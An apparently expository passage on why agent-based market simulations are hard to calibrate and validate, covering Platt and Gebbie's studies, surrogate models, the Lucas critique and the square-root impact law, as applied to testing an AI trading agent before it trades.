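*The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading* (Platt and Gebbie, 2016) examined Jacob Leal and colleagues' flash-crash model. In that model, slower traders switch between trend following and value trading, while high-frequency traders become active after a large enough price change. With the published parameters, the model passed the usual test of producing returns with heavy tails and almost no autocorrelation, and absolute returns whose autocorrelation fades slowly.

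They then calibrated its ten free parameters to a week of one-minute prices for Anglo American on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange in November 2013. The five statistics were the mean, standard deviation and kurtosis of the log price, the largest gap between the simulated and real distributions, and the Hurst exponent, which measures how quickly typical price changes grow as the time interval lengthens. A single search took seven to ten hours on a workstation with 32 parallel processes, even with only five simulations for each candidate set of parameters.

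Twenty searches with one method and 10 with another each started from random parameters. Only one parameter, *δ*, settled near the same value across the searches. It sets the average growth of fundamental value and of the slower traders' order prices. Two others, which control the randomness in those series, had a visible but weaker effect on the fit. The remaining seven, including the strength of trend following and value trading and the numbers of fast and slow traders, had small, erratic effects.

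The standard error Platt and Gebbie report for the first method implies that the estimated number of high-frequency traders had a standard deviation of about 4,400 across the 20 searches. Picking numbers at random from the starting range of 100 to 10,000 would give a standard deviation of about 2,900, so the searches did not narrow the number down.

The best result from each method shows what this means for a tester:

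| | First method | Second method | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of trend following | 0.0433 | 0.0025 | – |
| Strength of value trading | 0.0068 | 0.0222 | – |
| Standard deviation of log price | 0.029 to 0.045 | 0.026 to 0.053 | 0.030 |
| Hurst exponent | 0.51 to 0.52 | 0.56 to 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Kurtosis | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.9 to 2.6 | 1.2 |

In the first market, a trend follower responds to a one-cent price change about six times as strongly as a value trader responds to a one-cent mispricing. In the second, the response is about a ninth as strong. Both markets fit the data reasonably well except for kurtosis, so a tester has little reason to prefer one over the other based on fit.

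The success with *δ* is less impressive than it looks, because even a crude comparison of average prices would be enough to rule out a value such as 0.1% growth a minute, which would raise prices roughly tenfold over the week's 2,300 minutes. A poor choice of *δ* could raise the objective function above 20 million, while the parameters with erratic estimates rarely raised it above 5,000. When the researchers let only four parameters vary, fewer than the number of statistics, the estimates of *δ* again stabilized, but those of the numbers of traders did not.

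Jacob Leal and colleagues studied flash crashes by varying the number of high-frequency traders in a model. Platt and Gebbie question whether such an experiment reveals anything about a real market if that number can't be linked to the market's data. The objection is fair for predictions about a particular exchange. But it doesn't rule out an effect on crashes in the model, because none of the five statistics measures crashes.

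Platt and Gebbie's second study, *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (2016), used a simpler model by Preis and colleagues. In this model, 250 traders place limit orders and 250 place market orders, each for one unit. Limit order prices depend on the current order book, which Platt and Gebbie had hoped would make the other parameters easier to recover. They used the same prices and statistics as before, with six free parameters.

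All 20 searches reached a similarly good fit with different parameters. The researchers then fitted the two parameters that determine order prices separately from the other four, repeating each search eight times:

| Parameter | Starting range | 95% interval for the average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical depth of new limit orders | 0 to 200 | 193 to 197 |
| Extra depth when market orders are one-sided | 0 to 20 | 18.7 to 19.4 |
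| Rate of limit orders | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.12 to 0.19 |
| Rate of market orders | 0 to 0.1 | 0.061 to 0.092 |
| Chance of cancellation | 0 to 0.1 | 0.065 to 0.096 |
| Speed at which buying pressure changes | 0 to 0.1 | 0.016 to 0.041 |

Platt and Gebbie conclude that calibration can recover the parameters that set order prices, but not those that describe how traders behave. They suspect realistic order matching is the cause, because it links behaviour to price less directly than a price formula does.

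Even the first two rows probably overstate how precisely the parameters can be estimated from the data. The intervals hold the other four parameters fixed, and both lie near the top of their starting ranges. With all six parameters free, the best fit had an extra depth of 33 instead of 19, so the narrow interval around 19 leaves out the uncertainty from the rest of the model.

The second study had one encouraging result. In real markets, purchases tend to follow purchases and sales tend to follow sales for a long time. The model lacked this pattern with its published parameters but produced it after calibration, even though none of the five statistics measured it.

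Some of the difficulty may come from the method. Both studies used the method of simulated moments, which was among the methods that did worse in Platt's later comparison, and the weights favoured the mean and standard deviation over kurtosis. Platt and Gebbie acknowledge this and do not treat their findings as definitive. The data were also very limited, covering one week of prices for one share.

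### Different traders, identical prices

Sometimes even unlimited price data would not be enough. Consider two markets with 100 traders each, in which a net purchase of 500 shares raises the price by a penny. Each trader's order also has a random part, which is the same for everyone in its group:

| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Trend followers | 20 | 60 |
| Shares each buys after a 1p rise | 9 | 3 |
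| Standard deviation of each one's random order | 15 | 5 |
| Value traders | 80 | 40 |
| Shares each buys when the price is 1p too low | 2 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of each one's random order | 5 | 10 |

In both markets, trend followers together buy 180 shares after a 1p rise, and value traders buy 160 when the price is 1p too low. The random orders add up to standard deviations of 300 and 400 shares. The price follows

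*P*<sub>t+1</sub> = *P*<sub>t</sub> + [180(*P*<sub>t</sub> − *P*<sub>t−1</sub>) + 160(*V* − *P*<sub>t</sub>) + random orders]/500,

with prices in pence and *V* as the fundamental value. Because only the group totals enter this equation, the markets have the same volatility: price changes have a standard deviation of 1.14p in both. They also have the same tail exponent, the same autocorrelations and the same likelihood for any price history. Neither simulated moments nor a Bayesian method can tell them apart from prices.

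The difference would appear if an AI agent drove ten trend followers out of business. The trend followers' combined response to a 1p rise would fall from 180 shares to 90 in market A, but only to 150 in market B.

If traders switch groups over time, as in Franke and Westerhoff's models, the resulting changes in volatility provide some information about the share of traders in each group. But the estimates for past profits suggest that a short price history may provide very little.

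### Ways to narrow the parameters down

A modeller can use every order instead of one price a minute. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* describes each state of the order book by its spread and its balance of bids and offers, which leaves few enough states to estimate the rates of different events directly. Order data also includes detailed timing, which one-minute prices lack. Many events follow one another after about the time a message takes to reach the exchange and return, which suggests that several traders are reacting to the same event. But because the orders are anonymous, a modeller still cannot tell whether 20 traders sent orders for nine shares each or 60 traders sent orders for three each.

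**Records of individual accounts** would let a researcher tell markets A and B apart by counting the accounts that buy after a rise and measuring how much each one buys. Hayes and colleagues used regulators' data this way for their E-mini model. Vyetrenko and colleagues note that such records are rarely public, though a firm can calibrate part of a simulation with data on its own strategies. A trader may also run several strategies through one account, so some guesswork remains even with these records.

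Platt points out that modellers can sometimes read parameters straight from data instead of searching for them. In the second order-book study, calibration failed to recover four parameters. Three of them are the rates of limit orders, market orders and cancellations, which an exchange records. Counting these events would probably work better than inferring their rates from prices. The modeller would still have to adjust the counts, because the model's orders are all the same size, unlike real ones. Counting also cannot reveal a motive, such as how much loss a trader would accept before changing strategy.

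A tester can draw many parameter sets from the posterior, rather than choosing one best fit, and repeat the paired runs for each. If the AI agent widens the spread under all of them, the tester can report the direction of the effect without knowing which set is right. If it widens the spread under half of them and narrows it under the other half, the data don't establish the direction, which a tester using only the best fit would have missed.

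The range approach takes a lot of computation, since 100 parameter sets with 100 paired runs each require 20,000 simulated markets. It also covers only the parameters of one model. A tester who used Franke and Westerhoff's winning model would still miss any reaction to past profits, because the model leaves out that motive and no choice of parameters can add it.

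## Whether a fitted model responds correctly to a new trader

Even a perfect fit to today's market would only describe how traders behave without the new AI agent. Nobody observes the same market with and without the agent, so two models can both reproduce every recorded price but predict different effects from adding the agent.

### A good fit with the wrong response

Researchers can measure this kind of error when the system they want to predict is itself a simulation, because they can run it with and without a change. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models* with surrogates, which are fast approximations of a slow simulator. Their simulator modelled an epidemic rather than a market. People on a grid catch a disease from their neighbours, recover and later become susceptible again. The change is a lockdown that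 stops new infections for five time steps.

The researchers trained three types of surrogate in two ways, either on runs without lockdowns or on a mixture of runs with and without them. The table gives the typical error on new runs, where lower is better:

| Surrogate | Training runs | Error without lockdowns | Error when some runs have lockdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | No lockdowns | 3.0 | 49.4 |
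| Neural network | Mixture | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Epidemic equations | No lockdowns | 4.4 | 22.4 |
| Epidemic equations | Mixture | 18.4 | 8.2 |
| Equations and network | No lockdowns | 2.5 | 18.5 |
| Equations and network | Mixture | 3.6 | 3.4 |

For all three types of surrogate, training without lockdowns gave a better fit to ordinary runs but much worse predictions once lockdowns were possible. One surrogate trained this way predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections. In the original simulator, any lockdown is better than none, but one of the five neural networks trained without lockdowns ranked no lockdown as the best policy.

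The surrogates ran about three times as fast as the simulator, which would help a tester who needs thousands of paired runs. But the training minimises the average error across interventions, so a surrogate can still be badly wrong about one of them. A surrogate is also trained to match the simulator, so one built for an ABIDES market would reproduce whatever ABIDES gets wrong about an AI agent's effect.

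### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticised how economists evaluated government policy. They estimated from past data how people responded to economic conditions, then used the estimates to predict the effect of a new policy. But people had chosen those responses under the old policy and might choose differently under the new one. *ADAGE* (2025), which presents a framework for agent-based models, paraphrases the argument: a model consists of people's decision rules, and the best rules depend on the environment, so a change in policy changes the model.

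A simulated market maker can also fit past data but respond wrongly to a new trader. In the earlier break-even example, a real market maker quotes half a penny either side of the price when 10% of its trades are with fast, informed traders. A modeller who sees only the quotes might program the simulated one to always quote half a penny. This fits the data until an AI agent raises the share of informed trades to 20%. The real market maker then needs to quote a full penny to break even, while the simulated one keeps quoting half a penny and loses money.

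The critique applies mainly to predictions of strategic reactions. Mechanical reactions follow from the exchange's matching rules, which don't depend on who is trading. Predictions of rule-based reactions hold as long as traders keep their rules, though a fitted rule can still be wrong in conditions the data don't cover.

*How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) quotes passages in which Lucas treats a policy as a rule that generates a government's actions over time. The distinction between a rule and a single action matters for trading agents too. Other traders have little reason to rewrite their programs after one unexpected sale of 300 shares, but they do have a reason if an agent sells every afternoon.

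*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) argues that estimates from past data remain useful if the change is small and the horizon is short, because people need time to notice it. How much time they need depends on how clearly the change affects their profits. If the AI agent costs a market maker an average of *L* a day, and the market maker's daily profit has a standard deviation of *s*, the loss reaches two standard errors after

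(2*s*/*L*)² days.

A firm that loses £1,000 a day, with a standard deviation of £10,000, would need 400 trading days to detect the loss from its daily results. With a standard deviation of £2,000, it would need 16 days, and a firm that analyses individual trades could notice sooner. A prediction based on fixed rules may therefore stay accurate for more than a year for some traders but only a few weeks for others.

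### Whether learning solves the problem

One response to the Lucas critique is to let the simulated traders change their rules. For this reason, *ABIDES-Economist* (2024), which simulates a whole economy, lets all its agents learn. *ADAGE* has one layer that learns the agents' rules and another that adjusts the conditions they face. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that language models are less vulnerable to the critique because they can reason about a new situation instead of following hard-coded rules.

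Learning would help in the example above, because a simulated market maker that tried different quotes would probably discover that half a penny no longer covered its losses. But the modeller would have replaced an assumption about quotes with assumptions about the reward, the learning rate and what the trader can observe. These are no easier to estimate from market data and can affect the results just as much, as the learning settings did for Dou and colleagues' speculators. The settings may also change when the AI agent starts trading, since a firm that starts losing money might retrain its program more often or buy a different one.

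A modeller who assumes a Nash equilibrium doesn't need a learning rule, but has to assume that traders have finished adapting and that the list of strategies includes their best responses. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) points out that traders may also change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to the expectations that Lucas emphasised. For example, a trading desk might withdraw because its risk manager has lost confidence, even if staying would be profitable.

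An agent can be good at earning rewards without behaving like a real trader. In *Policy-focused Agent-based Modeling using RL Behavioral Models* (2020), reinforcement learning agents could outperform the usual adaptive rules in a simple game and in a model of influenza. This is good evidence that these agents can pursue a goal, but real traders may pursue the same goal less well or have a different one.

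### Comparing simulated and measured impact

Modellers can at least check how a simulator responds to a large order, because researchers have measured the impact of many real ones. The benchmark is again the square-root law, in which impact is proportional to the square root of order size and the coefficient *Y* sets the overall scale. If quadrupling an order in a simulator quadrupled its impact instead of doubling it, an AI agent trained there would learn to avoid large orders too much.

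The best evidence for the square-root law comes from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, whose records identify the account behind each order. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) made 2,299 estimates of the exponent, covering all heavily traded shares from 2012 to 2019. The average was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Artificial data that followed the law exactly gave the same average and a standard deviation of 0.062, so most of the variation between shares could be sampling error. The average coefficient *Y* was 0.842. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) used 1,012 reconstructed orders for Apple shares and obtained a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.32 to 0.66. This includes 0.5 and excludes 1, the exponent if impact were proportional to order size.

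Few simulators come close. Nigmatulin and colleagues tested 13 models on five US shares, and none passed their test, which required an exponent within 0.10 of 0.5 and *Y* between 0.5 and 1. The five neural generators had exponents from 0.63 to 1.21. Two models with random traders showed no measurable law, and a model whose order rates depend on the state of the order book had a *Y* of only 0.09 for AMD. The researchers also added laws with known exponents to replayed data. Their method recovered these exponents with a slight downward bias, so the neural generators' true exponents are probably further from 0.5 than measured. However, they tested only one pattern of orders.

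An agent-based model did much better in a different test. Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law*, simulated 2,000 shares, each with 20 institutions that split large orders, 3 to 10 market makers, 100 to 400 small investors and three traders that react to news. The average exponent was 0.539 and the average *Y* was 0.934. They then changed one feature at a time in a smaller set of 20 shares:

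| Market | Exponent | *Y* |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.549 | 0.98 |
| Institutions don't split orders | 0.324 | 0.22 |
| No market makers | 0.386 | 0.51 |
| Momentum traders added | 0.549 | 0.98 |

The experiment gives a plausible explanation of the law, in which market makers refill the order book between the pieces of a large order. It is weaker evidence that the model would respond correctly to a new trader, because the researchers calibrated the model against the Tokyo results and measured orders from institutions already in the model. Adding momentum traders also changed neither number, although such traders can determine whether a market absorbs a shock or amplifies it. A simulator could therefore match the law with too many or too few momentum traders.

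The law also reveals little about strategic reactions. In *The "double" square-root law*, Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) randomly reassigned the trader identities in the Tokyo data. This created large "orders" out of pieces that different traders had submitted, and their impact followed the same law. The researchers conclude that impact is mechanical, meaning that it doesn't depend on the information behind an order. This definition still includes reactions by other traders, such as market makers who raise their prices after any purchase. A simulated market in which nobody ever learns to recognise the AI agent could match the law just as well.

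It is also unclear how much the shuffled orders themselves moved prices. Nobody decided to place them, so their measured impact must partly reflect the other orders around them. Maitrier and colleagues cite more direct evidence of cause and effect from an unpublished 2010 experiment, in which completely random market orders moved prices much as other orders do.

In the Tokyo account records, market makers who had just sold shares tended to ask a higher price for the next ones. The more cautious market makers raised their price by at least about 2% of daily volatility after the first sale, and by smaller amounts after each further sale. Comparing simulated market makers with these figures would test their individual behaviour more directly than the square-root law does.

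### Predicting a change that has already happened

A stricter test uses a known change in a real market:

1. The modeller fits the simulation only to data from before the change.
2. The modeller fixes the parameters, makes the same change in the simulation and records the prediction.
3. The modeller compares the prediction with what happened, after subtracting any change in similar shares that were not affected.

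The test is informative only if the model could fail it. Suppose a share has a spread of 2 cents and the exchange raises the tick size, the smallest price step, from 1 cent to 5. The spread has to widen to at least 5 cents, so any model with an order book will predict that. It is harder to predict how many shares will wait at the best price and whether *Y* will change. Sato and Kanazawa list the second as an open question.

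Trading halts are another candidate. The review *Agent-based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bank of England simulation in which faster high-frequency traders made flash crashes more common, while halts triggered by large price moves made them rarer and smaller. A modeller could compare such predictions with what happened when an exchange introduced halts.

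Rain disrupts the microwave links that the fastest traders use between Chicago and New York, so a modeller could use it to test how a fitted model responds to faster traders. The modeller would fit the model to data from dry days, slow down its fastest traders and check whether trading costs fall by as much as they did on rainy days.

One correct prediction is weak evidence that a model works, because a model that guesses the direction of a change is right half the time. It would guess all of five independent changes correctly only 3% of the time. Modellers also often know the outcome of a past change before they build the model, and a language model may have read about it. Even a model that predicted many past changes correctly may not predict how traders react to an AI agent, because an exchange announces a change such as a new tick size to everyone, while an AI agent arrives anonymously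 and other traders may take months to notice it.

### Repeating the experiment with different traders

A tester can also repeat the paired runs with many plausible background populations, not just many parameter sets of one model, and report how often the agent's effect has the same sign. If the agent widens the spread in all of 100 randomly drawn populations, the tester can be 95% confident that it would do so in at least 97% of populations drawn the same way, since 0.97<sup>100</sup> is about 0.05. This result doesn't apply to populations that the tester never considered.

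Tests should therefore vary the types of trader as well as their numbers. Across Zhou and colleagues' 2,000 simulated shares, which differed in the numbers of market makers and small investors, the impact exponent had a standard deviation of 0.048. Removing the market makers changed the exponent by 0.16. A tester who varied only the numbers would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty. A reasonable set of populations for testing an AI agent would include some with fixed rules, some in equilibrium and some that keep learning.

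Agreement between these populations is reassuring only if they don't share a questionable assumption. For example, the price may recover after the agent's sale in every population because they all contain value traders who know what the asset is worth. Reporting only the direction of the average effect can also leave out the most important result. If the agent slightly narrows the spread in 97 populations and causes a crash in three, the tester should report the three crashes and find out what those populations have in common.

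### Which uses are defensible

Whether these tests are good enough depends on what the model is for. Most of the examples below come from Borsos and colleagues' review:

| Use | Example | What the model has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a mechanism | Traders who decide at different speeds make extreme price moves more likely | Whether the mechanism could operate in a real market |
| Devising a stress scenario | More passive funds increase the risk of very large moves in bond yields | Whether the scenario is plausible |
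| Comparing rules | A ban on short selling reduces volatility but makes extreme losses more likely | Which rule works better |
| Forecasting numbers | Growth and inflation in a national economy | The size of changes |
| Clearing an AI agent for trading | A firm's new execution agent | The size of its effect, rare failures and rivals' later strategies |

Weak validation is acceptable for the first two uses because a mechanism or scenario can be worth investigating even if the model exaggerates its effect. Comparing rules is also defensible if the model's errors affect each rule similarly. But a model can get even the ranking wrong, as the surrogate that ranked no lockdown as the best policy did, so the comparison should hold across different populations.

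Forecasting needs much stronger evidence, and some exists. Borsos and colleagues describe an agent-based model of the Austrian economy that competes with standard models on data it was not fitted to. A later version for the euro area generally forecast three recent crises significantly better than the standard models. These results show that agent-based models can do more than explain the past, but forecasting national output well does not show that a model can predict how market makers will respond to a new algorithm. Borsos and colleagues also acknowledge that precise calibration is difficult, especially when data are scarce.

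Sceptics make the more basic objection that the researcher programs the agents and then observes what they do, and so is "both judge and jury", as *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* puts it. Platt and Gebbie, who could not link their models' behavioural parameters to market data, suggest that a useful model might not depend on the details of traders' behaviour at all. Such a model could predict spreads, but could hardly predict strategic reactions.

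Modellers can reply that every alternative also makes assumptions. Market replay assumes that nobody reacts to the agent's orders, which is clearly wrong for a large order. The assumptions in an agent-based model are at least explicit, so others can change them and rerun the simulation. This is a good reason to prefer a responsive simulation to replay, but it doesn't make the simulation accurate enough to approve an agent. Goldstein's argument that AI agents don't distinguish an experiment from a real market doesn't establish that accuracy either, because the tester also has to model the other traders correctly.

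A simulation is more useful for finding reasons to hold an agent back than for showing that it is safe. If the agent causes crashes in several plausible populations of simulated traders, the firm has good grounds to change it or limit its orders. If it causes none, the firm has ruled out only the problems that those populations could produce.

A firm that deploys its agent could start with small orders and let the agent trade only on randomly chosen days. Comparing those days with the others would measure some of the other traders' real reactions, much as the random orders did in 2010. The comparison would miss any change that persists on days when the agent doesn't trade, such as a market maker permanently widening its spread after noticing the agent.
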